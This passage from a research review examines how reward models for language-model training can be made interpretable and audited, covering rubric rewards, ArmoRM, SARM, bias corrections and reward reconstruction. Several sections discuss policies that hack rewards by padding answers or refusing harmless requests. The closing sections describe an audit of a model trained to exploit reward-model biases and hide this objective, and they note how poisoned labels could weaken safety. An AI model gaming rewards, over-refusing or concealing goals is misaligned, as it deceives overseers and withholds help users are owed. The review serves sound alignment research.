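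The researchers then added a penalty for sycophancy. To stop the models from simply contradicting users, the penalty also covered judgments that moved away from the user's opinion. To measure its effect, the researchers asked the trained models to rate the same piece of writing for a user who liked it and for one who disliked it. The gap between the ratings shrank substantially for all three models. It also shrank for written arguments, although the models had trained on feedback about poems and mathematical solutions.

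A rubric can also keep a reward model from learning a bias. In another experiment, the models recommended one of two jobs to a person with a typically male or female name. Women made up at least 90% of workers in one job and at most 10% in the other. The researchers altered a growing share of the preference data to favour the stereotypical recommendation, then trained neural reward models and rubric rewards on the altered data.

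Policies trained with the neural reward models made more stereotypical recommendations as the bias in the data increased, and the bias spread to their film recommendations. Policies trained with the rubric rewards changed little. The rubric has an item for treating people differently because of their gender, but none for which gender got which job, so the formula could penalise or reward unequal treatment in general but could not directly favour the stereotype.

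The comparison was not quite even, because the neural models trained on 400 comparisons, all from the job task, while the rubric weights were fitted to 200 of those plus unaltered rankings from the other three tasks, which may have diluted the bias. The same restriction would also stop a rubric from learning a legitimate preference that its writers forgot to include. Gaebler and colleagues warn that any behaviour missing from the rubric remains outside the developer's direct control, and that training may push the policy towards it.

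### What the judge leaves opaque

As with the made-up sum of helpfulness and honesty, a developer can see how much each score adds to a rubric reward but not how the judge arrived at that score.

Breaking the reward into criteria makes the judge easier to check. People can label a sample of responses and compare their labels with the judge's, as OpenAI's researchers did with 518 examples. This is worth doing because their judges' accuracy ranged from 44% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest. But such comparisons work best for plain questions, such as whether a response contains an apology. Careful people could disagree about "treating the user as an intelligent adult", one of the four items that Gaebler and colleagues used to adjust helpfulness. They tested whether a judge scored such items consistently, which doesn't establish that the scores were correct.

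Their set-up adds another difficulty, because the same model, Gemma, scored the responses, ranked them and then learned from the result. If Gemma can't detect a fault, its scores and rankings won't reflect it, and training won't correct it.

### Do a judge's written reasons explain its verdict?

Some judges, called generative reward models, are language models that write an assessment before scoring a response or choosing between two. Gunjal and colleagues mention several from 2025, including RM-R1, J1 and the Reward Reasoning Model. The judges in the constitution experiments also wrote a short justification for each score.

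Such reasons explain the verdict only if they are faithful to how the model reached it. Because they are easy to read, a developer may treat the model as interpretable even when they are not faithful.

Experiments on language models give reason to doubt that a model's written reasoning shows what determined its answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), which examines this problem in judges, summarises the earlier evidence. Turpin and colleagues showed that models often relied on hidden cues in a prompt without mentioning them in their reasoning. Later researchers gave more advanced reasoning models hints, which the models seldom mentioned even when the hints had clearly changed their answers. These models were answering questions rather than scoring responses, so the evidence about reward models is indirect. But a generative reward model works in the same way, and its verdict could just as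 easily depend on a cue it doesn't mention.

Training a model to write better reasons may not help. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model grading written reasoning has only the text as input, so it can't distinguish reasoning that produced the answer from reasoning made up to justify it. Rewarding the text therefore encourages fluent, confident rationalisations. If developers instead reward only correct verdicts, the written reasons need not match how the model reached its verdicts.

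Developers also can't rely on another judge to check the reasoning. *C2-Faith* (2026) tests whether judges notice when researchers replace a step in a sound argument with one that doesn't follow, or delete some of the steps. The best-performing judge varied by task. Even a judge that caught every such error would show only that the written argument is coherent, not that it led to the verdict.

Developers can still test a judge's stated reason as in the RewardExplainer checks, by changing a response and having the judge score it again. For example, if a judge praises an answer as thorough, developers can pad a poor answer with repetition and see whether the judge praises that too.

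## Can a reward be computed from named features inside the network?

Rubric rewards need a judge to grade each response many times. An ordinary reward model needs only a single pass through a network, which ends in a weighted sum of unnamed numbers. Several teams have kept the single pass and tried to replace those numbers with numbers for named features, such as honesty or profanity. The rest of the network stays opaque.

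### Nineteen ratings with changing weights

Preference data often begin as ratings, and converting them into comparisons loses information. A pair of responses rated 1 and 5 produces the same record as a pair rated 2 and 3. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that learns from the ratings themselves. The ratings cover 19 objectives from eight datasets, including helpfulness, honesty, safety, verbosity and five qualities of code.

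The team started with a conventional reward model that most of its members had already helped to train from Llama 3 8B, an open language model. They left its network unchanged and added a linear layer that turns the final internal state into 19 predicted ratings, r_1 to r_19. A smaller network, called the gate, reads the prompt and produces 19 weights, which cannot be negative and add up to 1. The reward is

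reward = g_1(prompt) × r′_1 + g_2(prompt) × r′_2 + … + g_19(prompt) × r′_19

where r′_i = r_i − λ_i × r_verbosity. The subtraction is there because most of the ratings rose with the verbosity rating, so a longer response would have earned more under almost every heading. The team set each λ_i so that the corrected rating had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset.

Suppose a response has corrected ratings of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and only these two objectives matter. For a question about algebra, the gate might give them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reward would be 0.81 + 0.02 = 0.83. For a question about explosives, the weights might be 0.2 and 0.8, and the same ratings would produce a reward of 0.18 + 0.16 = 0.34.

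Because the gate reads only the prompt, two responses to the same prompt always get the same weights. A developer can therefore split the difference between their rewards into 19 terms, and a policy can't shift the weights by rewording its response. But the gate is a network with three hidden layers and about six million parameters, so the developer can see which weights it produces for a prompt but not why it produces them.

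The weights can also be puzzling. In an online demonstration, Wang and colleagues scored a list of synonyms for "beautiful". The largest weight, 0.20, was on code complexity, though the request didn't involve code. The code complexity ratings came from a dataset of coding answers, so the data didn't define what "code complexity" would mean for a list of synonyms. Training apparently gave this score a large weight because it helped predict preferences, whatever it measures in ordinary prose.

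### Choosing which concepts to label

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of concepts that people understand and then computes its output from those concepts alone. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, apply this design to rewards:

reward = w_1(prompt) × c_1 + w_2(prompt) × c_2 + … + w_10(prompt) × c_10

The ten concepts are helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. As in ArmoRM, the weights depend on the prompt.

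Laguna and colleagues make several criticisms of ArmoRM. Some of its 19 ratings are near-duplicates, such as one for helpfulness learned from human annotators and another learned from GPT-4. The ratings come from different datasets, so no response has all 19, and Wang and colleagues did not test the ratings individually. For the bottleneck model, GPT-4o labelled which of two responses was better on each of the ten concepts, so researchers can check every concept score against labels kept out of training.

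Labels for every concept are expensive if people have to supply them. With 10,000 pairs of responses, ten concepts require 100,000 judgments. The researchers therefore let the model choose which labels to request, using the expected information gain:

gain = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

Here p is the probability, under one plausible version of the model, that the first response is better on the concept. The averages are taken over many such versions. H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and is highest when p is 0.5.

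If one version of the model gives p = 0.9 and another gives 0.1, the average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each version alone has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits. The label is worth collecting because it will show which version is wrong. If both versions give 0.5, the gain is zero, and a label would do little to improve the model.

Over five runs, this method improved the accuracy of the concept scores faster than choosing labels at random, which could lower the cost of labelling. Accuracy at predicting preferences stayed about the same whichever method the researchers used, even when the concept scores were less accurate. Developers who check only preference accuracy therefore won't notice when a named score is wrong.

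The experiments compared ways of choosing labels. They didn't compare the bottleneck with an opaque reward model, so they don't show how much the bottleneck reduces accuracy.

### Features that nobody labelled

SARM, the reward model from Zhang and colleagues, needs no ratings or concept labels. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite another network's internal state as a few active features out of many. The researchers ran about 50 million sentences from the web through Llama 3 and recorded the state of a middle layer at the end of each one. For each state x, the autoencoder computes

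z = TopK(W(x − b))

where W has one row for every feature and b is a learned constant. TopK keeps the k largest results and sets the rest to zero. A second matrix tries to rebuild x from z, and training reduces the error in the rebuilt version.

To make a reward model, the researchers discarded the layers above the middle one and connected the autoencoder's features directly to the score:

reward = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + … + w_M z_M

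They then trained the weights w and all the layers below the autoencoder on about 80,000 preference pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, keeping W fixed.

The internal state of Llama 3 8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. Zhang and colleagues used 16 times as many features (65,536) and set k to 192, which is 3/64 of 4,096. The score of one response is therefore a sum of up to 192 terms, and explaining why one response beat another can involve up to 384. Reviewing all 65,536 features at one minute each would take a person 27 working weeks. By comparison, the seizure score 2HELPS2B has six items, and APACHE IVa, the largest of the intensive care scores, has 142 variables.

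There were too many features to name by hand, so the researchers used GPT-4o. They ran the finished reward model on a separate set of responses and collected the passages that activated each feature. GPT-4o then described what the passages had in common and rated their consistency from 1 to 5. The feature "Harmful actions and advice" has a weight of −0.00088, and "Calculations and programming" has a weight of +0.00080.

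The ten features that Zhang and colleagues describe in most detail have weights of similar size, from about 0.00035 to 0.00089 in absolute value. If other features are like these, a typical score will be the sum of many small terms, and the top five features may explain little of it. The researchers don't report how many features it takes to account for most of a score.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter list of features. It selects the autoencoder features most closely associated with a particular preference and trains a small layer on top, with less than 1% of the usual trainable parameters. *SparseRM* reports that four of the ten leading features for truthfulness concern whether a statement is correct, and another is "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling". The names come from a public catalogue of features in the original language model. They are less likely to go out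 of date than the names in SARM, where training changes the layers that produce the features.

### How accurate are these models?

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful common test. It has 1,865 prompts in six categories. For most of them, the reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The "ties" category contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score all the right answers above the wrong ones without strongly favouring any one right answer.

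The scores below are from Zhang and colleagues, who took the figures for ArmoRM and Skywork from the test's public leaderboard. The number in each SARM model's name is its approximate size in billions of parameters.

| Reward model | Named features? | Overall | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM-4B | Yes | 73.6 | 91.3 | 79.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | No | 71.8 | 94.2 | 71.7 |
| SARM-4B, randomly initialised encoder | No | 68.4 | 88.9 | 64.9 |
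| ArmoRM | Yes | 66.5 | 82.2 | 66.3 |
| SARM-3B | Yes | 64.2 | 87.3 | 55.6 |
| SARM-2B | Yes | 62.5 | 84.9 | 56.0 |

Skywork-Llama-8B is the closest opaque counterpart to SARM-4B. Its developers trained it on the same 80,000 preference pairs, starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). But the comparison isn't controlled, because Zhang and colleagues did not train a conventional reward model of their own on the same base and data. The two models may therefore differ in their training settings as well as their design.

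SARM-4B's lead of 1.8 points is also too small to show that it is more accurate. Sampling alone gives each overall score a standard error of about 1.2 points. More than two-thirds of the lead comes from the ties category, which has only 102 prompts but counts as much as each of the others. On safety, SARM-4B scored 2.9 points lower than Skywork. The two models seem about equally accurate, which is impressive given that SARM-4B keeps only about half of the original network.

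Zhang and colleagues built the two smaller SARM models from a 3B version of Llama and did not compare them with a conventional model of that size. Their results still show that SARM could be made easier to read with little loss in score. When they reduced the number of active features in SARM-2B from 144 to 48, its score fell from 62.5 to 62.0. Halving the total number of features raised it to 63.0.

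How ArmoRM compares with other reward models depends on the test. On the original RewardBench, which is older and easier than RewardBench 2, it scored 89.0, while the conventional reward model whose network it was built on scored 83.6. But ArmoRM had also learned from the ratings in eight datasets, so the improvement may have come from those ratings rather than the named objectives. On RewardBench 2, it scored 5.3 points below Skywork-Llama-8B, though the two models had different training data.

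### Where do they stand against newer models?

The version of the SARM paper published by the AI conference AAAI in March 2026 still describes SARM-4B as the best of the models it compares, but the comparison leaves out several stronger ones. In Malik and colleagues' table of leading models, SARM-4B ranks eighteenth with a score of 73.8. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an opaque model with 8 billion parameters, ranks first with 84.1.

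Differences in training data probably explain more of this roughly ten-point gap than interpretability does. The newer Skywork models were trained on 26 million preference pairs, more than 300 times as many as SARM, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) stresses the quality of that data over the strength of the base model. Zhang and colleagues trained SARM only on the smaller dataset, so we don't know how much of the gap it could close with the larger one.

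Systems based on written criteria had done better by mid-2026. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists one with a score of 82.3, just behind the leading Skywork model. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines rubric scores with an overall rating and automatic checks, and beats that Skywork model. These systems use large language models as judges, so they need much more computation per response than SARM.

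A difference of a few points on this test may not matter much for training. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models and found that those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Results were much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different base models. A developer could therefore give up several points of accuracy for a more readable reward model and still get a similarly good policy, at least by the usual measures of general ability.

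Nobody has tested this with SARM, because Zhang and colleagues trained no policies. When they claim better "alignment performance", they mean scores on this benchmark. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trains a small policy on preferences derived from ArmoRM's objectives, but uses ArmoRM's own ratings to judge the results. If the honesty rating partly measured something else, the policy could learn that other thing and still be rated more honest.

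### Do the names stay true?

A score named after one concept can also carry information about something else, which the model then uses. Researchers call this "concept leakage", and in 2025 Makonnen and colleagues proposed a way to measure it with information theory. Leakage is possible because a predicted rating isn't limited to the few values an annotator can choose. Two responses may both deserve a 3 for honesty, but the network can predict 3.05 for one and 3.00 for the other.

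Differences this small can affect the result. When Wang and colleagues trained ArmoRM's gate, they multiplied its rewards by a scaling factor that started at 100. At that setting, a response whose reward is 0.01 higher than another's has a predicted σ(1) ≈ 73% chance of being preferred. One point on the 0-to-4 scale used for some of the ratings equals 0.2 in ArmoRM's units, so if a single objective had all the weight, a difference of 0.05 points would produce this preference. That difference may be legitimate, since a prediction of 3.05 can mean a slightly higher chance that an annotator would give a 4. But it may also reflect length, tone or anything else that tends to accompany honesty in the data.

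The correlation between ArmoRM's ratings and verbosity suggests that this happens. Wang and colleagues could correct for verbosity because they had a rating for it, but they couldn't do the same for unrated qualities. Their correction also removes only the average relationship on one dataset, and a policy in training may produce responses unlike those in it.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) tested ArmoRM on pairs of responses that differed in one respect. On three pairs that differed in length, ArmoRM showed almost no preference. On two pairs that differed in confidence, it favoured the more confident response, although confidence is not one of its 19 objectives. Five pairs are far too few to be conclusive, but leakage would produce this pattern.

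How strongly training encourages leakage depends on the design. Wang and colleagues fitted ArmoRM's ratings only to the ratings in the data and kept them fixed while training the gate, so any unwanted information came from the underlying network, which had already learned to predict preferences. Laguna and colleagues trained their model on concept labels and preferences together. If the concept scores can't fully explain people's choices, the network can reduce its loss by encoding the missing information in those scores. Laguna and colleagues also tried language models that had probably seen the dataset before. In these models, the concepts were strongly correlated with one another, and adding concept labels did not improve performance.

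SARM has the weakest protection because its lower layers learn only from preferences, and no label penalises them for changing what a feature responds to. The autoencoder learned its features from the original Llama, but in the finished reward model it receives states from layers that have since changed. Zhang and colleagues named the features after this training, so the names describe the finished model, but their paper does not report whether the features became less consistent during training.

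SARM's high accuracy is not evidence that its features still mean what they did in Llama. Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size and trained the reward model as before. It scored 68.4, compared with 73.6 for the full design. They emphasise the 5.2-point drop, which does suggest that the trained features help. But the random version still scored far above the 25% expected from guessing, so training can send most of the information needed to predict preferences through features that began with no meaning.

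Some of the published names describe their features only loosely. The feature called "Ethical considerations" has a positive weight and is activated by the sentence "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A policy might therefore earn part of its reward for ethics by ending every response with a polite offer of help. The feature called "Violence and crime" has a negative weight, and GPT-4o's description says it also responds to some text about safety equipment.

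Other features have no name, because GPT-4o could describe a feature only if some passage in the test data had activated it. Zhang and colleagues say that the number of interpretable features is usually smaller than the total. The unnamed features may hardly affect the scores of familiar responses, but they are more likely to affect the scores of unusual responses, which policy training can make common.

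### What can a developer do with them?

Named features are useful even when the names are imperfect, because a developer can change a feature's weight and observe the effect. Zhang and colleagues took the feature most closely associated with safe responses in a separate dataset, multiplied its weight by a constant, and scored the RewardBench 2 responses again. Rewards rose clearly for correct responses to safety prompts but hardly changed for all other responses, including incorrect ones to the same prompts.

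Part of this result follows from the formula, since changing a weight can't affect a response in which the feature is inactive. But the experiment shows that this feature is active mainly in good responses to safety prompts, which we couldn't know from its name alone. The researchers picked the most promising safety feature, so others may be less precise. They also changed only the scores, and it is still unknown whether a policy trained on the new scores would behave more safely.

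On the evidence so far, reward models with a readable last step lose little accuracy. SARM roughly matches its closest opaque counterpart, ArmoRM's losses and gains can't be separated from the effects of differences in data, and nobody has measured whether the concept bottleneck reduces accuracy.

The gain in understanding is also modest. A developer can see which named terms raised a score, notice an odd one and adjust its weight. As with rubric scores, though, the developer cannot see how the network computed each term. Rudin argued that an interpretable model provides its own faithful explanation. For these reward models, that is true of the final sum but not of the names of its terms, which developers have to test as they would any explanation made after training.

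## What does examining an opaque reward model reveal?

An ordinary reward model doesn't break its score into named terms, so developers have to investigate it after training. They can compare the scores it gives to different responses, study the preference data it learned from, or trace how the network computes a score.

### Scoring every one-word answer

A reward model can score any text, so researchers can test it on every possible response if the responses are short enough. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each one score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol, and each vocabulary contained about 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

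Two models from the same developer produced quite different rankings. The one built on Gemma 2 ranked "LOVE" highest and gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. The one built on Llama 3.2 ranked "freedom" highest and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that such words are more common in the training data's rejected responses, so a model can learn to penalise the words themselves. They could not confirm this because developers document their training data poorly.

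The researchers also compared the reward models' rankings with those from a website where visitors repeatedly choose between two things, people or concepts. Among more than 7,000 items, the visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The visitors are not a representative sample, but the models' rankings also differed from one another. The average rank correlation was 0.55 between two models and 0.29 between a model and the visitors. The top-ranked item was "Unconditional love" for five models, "Sports bra" for one, and the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach" for ArmoRM, the model with 19 named objectives. Developers therefore can't assume that what they learn about one reward model applies to another.

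Testing every response quickly becomes impossible as length increases, since a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows 66 billion two-token responses. For longer responses, the researchers used a program that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. The Gemma model scored "LOVE" at 4.6 points, but scored the same word in bold markup, with a pair of asterisks on each side, at 9.0. A policy in training could learn to add the same markup to raise its score.

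### Reading the preference data

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, question whether results from one-word answers extend to realistic prompts, and they study the preference data instead. They convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the difference using 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model names each feature from examples, and another checks the name on new pairs. The researchers then estimate how each feature relates to people's choices:

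P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

The length term stops a feature from getting credit merely because it is common in longer responses.

Across seven public datasets, the named features predicted which response people chose with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for an opaque reward model. Guessing would give 0.5, so they achieved about two-thirds of the opaque model's improvement over guessing. The researchers excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics.

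One dataset came from LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two chatbot responses. Refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and in the examples users often preferred unsafe content to a proper refusal. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a small reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 was still below half, at 46.2%, but a model trained on the original labels scored only 8.9%. Guessing would score 25%, so the original labels had taught that model to favour unsafe responses. Reversing the labels did not measurably change the model's other abilities.

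Other features are harder to interpret. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points. Three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically left or centre, and the examples suggest they disliked these responses because sustainability was irrelevant to the question. But a reward model might learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it. The data can't show which rule a model learned, so developers also have to test the model.

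### Confident wrong answers and other biases

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for specific biases. The models included Skywork-V2 Llama 8B (the top model on RewardBench 2) and the older DeBERTa.

Researchers tested reward models for a bias against uncertainty by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some of the answers to questions from four collections. A good reward model should still score a hedged correct answer above a plainly stated wrong one. Hedging the correct answer reduced how often the models chose it by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On school mathematics questions, Skywork-V2 Llama 8B scored the hedged correct answer above the wrong one only 26.5% of the time. It scored a hedged wrong answer above the same answer stated plainly less than 1% of the time. Training against this model would tend to produce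 a policy that sounds certain whether or not it is right.

To test the effect of length, the researchers used a language model to help write three answers to each mathematics problem: a wrong one averaging 184 words, a short correct one averaging 171, and a long correct one averaging 477. DeBERTa scored the correct answer above the wrong one 49.5% of the time when the correct answer was short and 83.7% when it was long, so it was mostly rewarding length. The four newer models did worse when the correct answer was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove a bias toward long answers and seem to have overcorrected.

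The order of the possible answers also affected all five models. DeBERTa did best when the correct answer came last, and the others generally did better when it came first.

### Removing a direction

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove these biases without retraining the models. For uncertainty, they collected pairs of answers that differed only in the hedge and recorded the network's final internal state for each. They averaged the states for the hedged answers, subtracted the average for the plain answers and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p, which represents hedging. For any new response with internal state h, they compute

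h′ = h − (p · h) p

and calculate the score from h′. The product p · h measures how far the state extends in the hedging direction, and the subtraction removes exactly that part.

Suppose the internal state has only two numbers, and the second represents hedging. A plain answer has the state (2, 1) and a hedged one has (2, −1). With final weights of 1 and 0.6, their scores are 2.6 and 1.4. Setting the second number to zero gives both answers a score of 2.0.

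When the model's last step is linear, with weights w, replacing w with w − (w · p) p makes the same correction. This edit to the final weights is much like changing the weight of a named feature, except that the researchers had to find the feature first.

The table shows the results for uncertainty and length. The loss from hedging is in percentage points, and the other columns show how often each model preferred the correct answer to the wrong one.

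| Reward model | Loss from hedging | Loss after correction | Short correct answer | Long correct answer | Long answer after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
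| DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |

The correction nearly eliminated the loss from hedging in the four newer models. It also reduced the length bias, although the reduction for Skywork-V2 Llama 8B was not statistically significant. After the correction, DeBERTa did no better than guessing on long answers, because removing its bias could not give it the ability to recognise correct mathematics.

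The side effects were small. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% when the researchers applied all the corrections together. They call this no significant loss, but they had chosen to tolerate a drop of up to five points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. In a more practical test, the models picked the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems. With the length correction, their picks were correct 62.8% of the time, up from 62.1%.

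The method worked less well for position bias. On multiple-choice mathematics, it reduced the gap in accuracy between answer positions from 27.7 to 4.3 points for DeBERTa, but only from 17.2 to 16.0 for Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B.

Removing a direction can also destroy useful information. The researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured the correlation between the label a model preferred and whether it had identified the correct answer. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-V2 Llama 8B. Removing only half of each component left the Llama model's correlation unchanged. Developers therefore need to test a correction on each reward model before relying on it.

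### Biases tied to useful signals

Sycophancy proved harder to remove. Fein and colleagues used only questions that a reward model answered correctly without help, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models favoured the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time, and the top-ranked model did so 31% of the time.

The researchers could not reduce this without causing other problems, such as making the models less likely to favour a user's correct suggestion. Agreeing with a user is often right, and the models' representations of agreement seem to overlap with those of signs of a good answer.

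They also report that reward models favour or penalise the writing styles of particular language models. For each of ten language models, they measured the probability it assigned to a response relative to the median of the other nine, then correlated this relative probability with the reward across 4,800 responses. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4, which corresponds to 4–16% of the variation in reward rankings. They argue that no single direction is likely to capture this bias.

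The evidence for a style bias is weaker than the evidence on hedging. The hedging test changed only the hedge, whereas responses typical of one language model may also differ in quality from others. Even a reward model that judged quality perfectly could therefore show some correlation between style and scores.

### Why a contribution is not a cause

All these tests require someone to suspect a bias first. The reward-lens software, by contrast, breaks down any score from a reward model by the parts of the network that contributed to it. Nadaf applied it to ArmoRM and an older Skywork model, both with 8 billion parameters.

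Each network has 32 layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other words, and the other part, called an MLP, processes the result. Both parts add numbers to a running total, which becomes the final internal state. Since the score is a weighted sum of that state, it splits into one term for each part:

reward = w · start + Σ (w · attention_l + w · MLP_l) + b

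Here "start" is the initial representation of the text, l runs over the layers and b is a constant. The sum is exact if w includes the network's final rescaling step. In both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of every 200 response pairs.

But a part's contribution doesn't show how the score would change if the part behaved differently. Suppose an early part detects a refusal and records it in numbers that the final weights multiply by zero. A later part uses those numbers to subtract 5 points. The early part contributes 0 and the later part −5, but there would be no penalty without the early part.

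Nadaf measured each part's causal effect by replacing its output for the preferred response with its output for the other response in the pair, then rerunning the network. For one pair about helpfulness, the last MLP of the Skywork model had the largest contribution, 5.6 points, but replacing its output had almost no effect. Replacing the first MLP's output changed the score by 30.3 points.

Across the 64 parts, the rank correlation between the size of a part's contribution and the size of its effect averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. If large contributions identified important causes, these correlations would be strongly positive.

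Each average comes from only three pairs of responses, because testing all 64 parts took about 30 minutes per pair, while calculating the contributions took 10 seconds. Skywork's three correlations ranged from −0.445 to −0.067, and ArmoRM's from −0.282 to 0.125. Six cases from a single-author study are enough to show that developers can't assume the two measures agree, but not to establish how often they disagree or that the relationship is usually negative.

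Swapping the last MLP's outputs may make little difference because it adds about the same amount to both responses' scores. This is more likely than Nadaf's suggestion that other parts compensate when a late part is replaced, because nothing after the last MLP could compensate for it. The 30.3-point effect of changing an early part is almost five times the average gap between responses in the helpfulness pairs, so the change may have put the network into a state that it never reaches with ordinary text.

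LIME and SHAP can mislead because they only approximate a model. The contributions here are exact, but they don't show what would change the score, which is what a developer usually wants to know.

### Testing features by changing the training data

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, look for groups of numbers inside a reward model that respond to safety. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs, mostly about safety. A sparse autoencoder then rewrote the internal states using 16,384 features. For each feature i, they calculated

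s_i = (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻) / (h_i⁺ + h_i⁻ + C)

where h_i⁺ and h_i⁻ are its total activity on preferred and rejected responses, and C prevents rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the highest-ranking features for their relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32.

The top feature shows why such labels need checking. GPT-4o described it as responding to content that promotes harmful or discriminatory material, but its score of +0.59 means it was more active in the preferred responses. The feature may instead respond to any discussion of such material, including refusals.

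To test the 32 features together, Li and colleagues used them to find the training pairs that most strongly favoured safe behaviour. They reversed the labels on those pairs and trained new reward models. The table shows the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on safety and chat questions after they reversed 5% of the labels.

| Labels reversed | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 89.1% |
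| Random pairs | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| Pairs chosen by the gap in reward | 81.1% | 54.5% |
| Pairs chosen by safety features | 75.1% | 90.5% |

The features identified pairs from which a reward model learns about safety, since reversing the labels on those pairs damaged safety and little else. Reversing only 0.5% of the labels, about 500 pairs, lowered safety accuracy to 86.9%. An attacker who could alter the data could also use the features to choose which labels to reverse. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety scores had a smaller effect, raising safety accuracy from 94.9% to 96.5%.

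This test doesn't show that the original reward model used those features to calculate its scores. A simple classifier that recognised refusals might have picked out many of the same pairs, and the researchers did not compare their method with one. They also did not directly change the features inside the reward model.

### Reconstructing a reward from a policy

Outsiders often have no access to a company's reward model or preference data. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to recover the reward by comparing a policy's responses before and after training. If training fully maximises reward minus the KL penalty, the formula for how the share of each response changes can be reversed:

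reward = β × ln(new probability / old probability) + constant

The constant is the same for every response to a given prompt. With β = 0.2, a response that became ten times more likely must have a reward 0.46 higher than one whose probability did not change.

The researchers don't need to know these probabilities. They train a new network to distinguish one response by the trained policy from four by the original. The score the network learns to give each response serves as the reconstructed reward.

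They tested this with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and original rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 and was lowest for ArmoRM. When they trained new policies on the reconstructed rewards, GPT-4 preferred the new policies' responses to the original policies' 46–49% of the time, so the two were hard to tell apart.

Beigi and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to split the reconstructed reward into features. They looked for features that contributed unusually heavily to responses already known to exploit the reward. For a policy that wrote overlong answers, they found 22 such features, including ones for padding and repetition. For a policy that refused too often, penalising the suspect features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful requests stayed about the same.

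The method can find only faults that have already affected the policy. Different rewards can also produce the same policy, so a close match in behaviour does not guarantee that the original reward used the same features. The last step needs about 100 to 500 known examples of reward hacking, so someone must already have noticed the problem.

### A blind audit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective without knowing what to look for. They trained a language model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, then trained it to conceal this. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the model had learned 52 false claims about what raises a reward model's score, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, even where it doesn't belong.

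Four teams investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the responses, and did not find it.

The result suggests that auditors need more than conversations with a model, but four teams are too few to show whether the weights or the data mattered more. The training data included documents that described the supposed biases in plain language. Ordinary preference data contain no such descriptions, so auditors would probably have more trouble identifying a naturally occurring bias.

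*Diff Mining*, a later method, doesn't require researchers to suspect a particular bias beforehand. It compares a model's word predictions with those it made before fine-tuning. The comparison highlighted words such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in another of the false beliefs. It also highlighted "AI", which hinted at the common theme.

The audited model was a policy rather than a reward model. The organisers also knew what they had hidden, so they could tell when a team had succeeded. Developers who audit a real reward model don't know how many faults it has.

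### Can an audit show that no faults remain?

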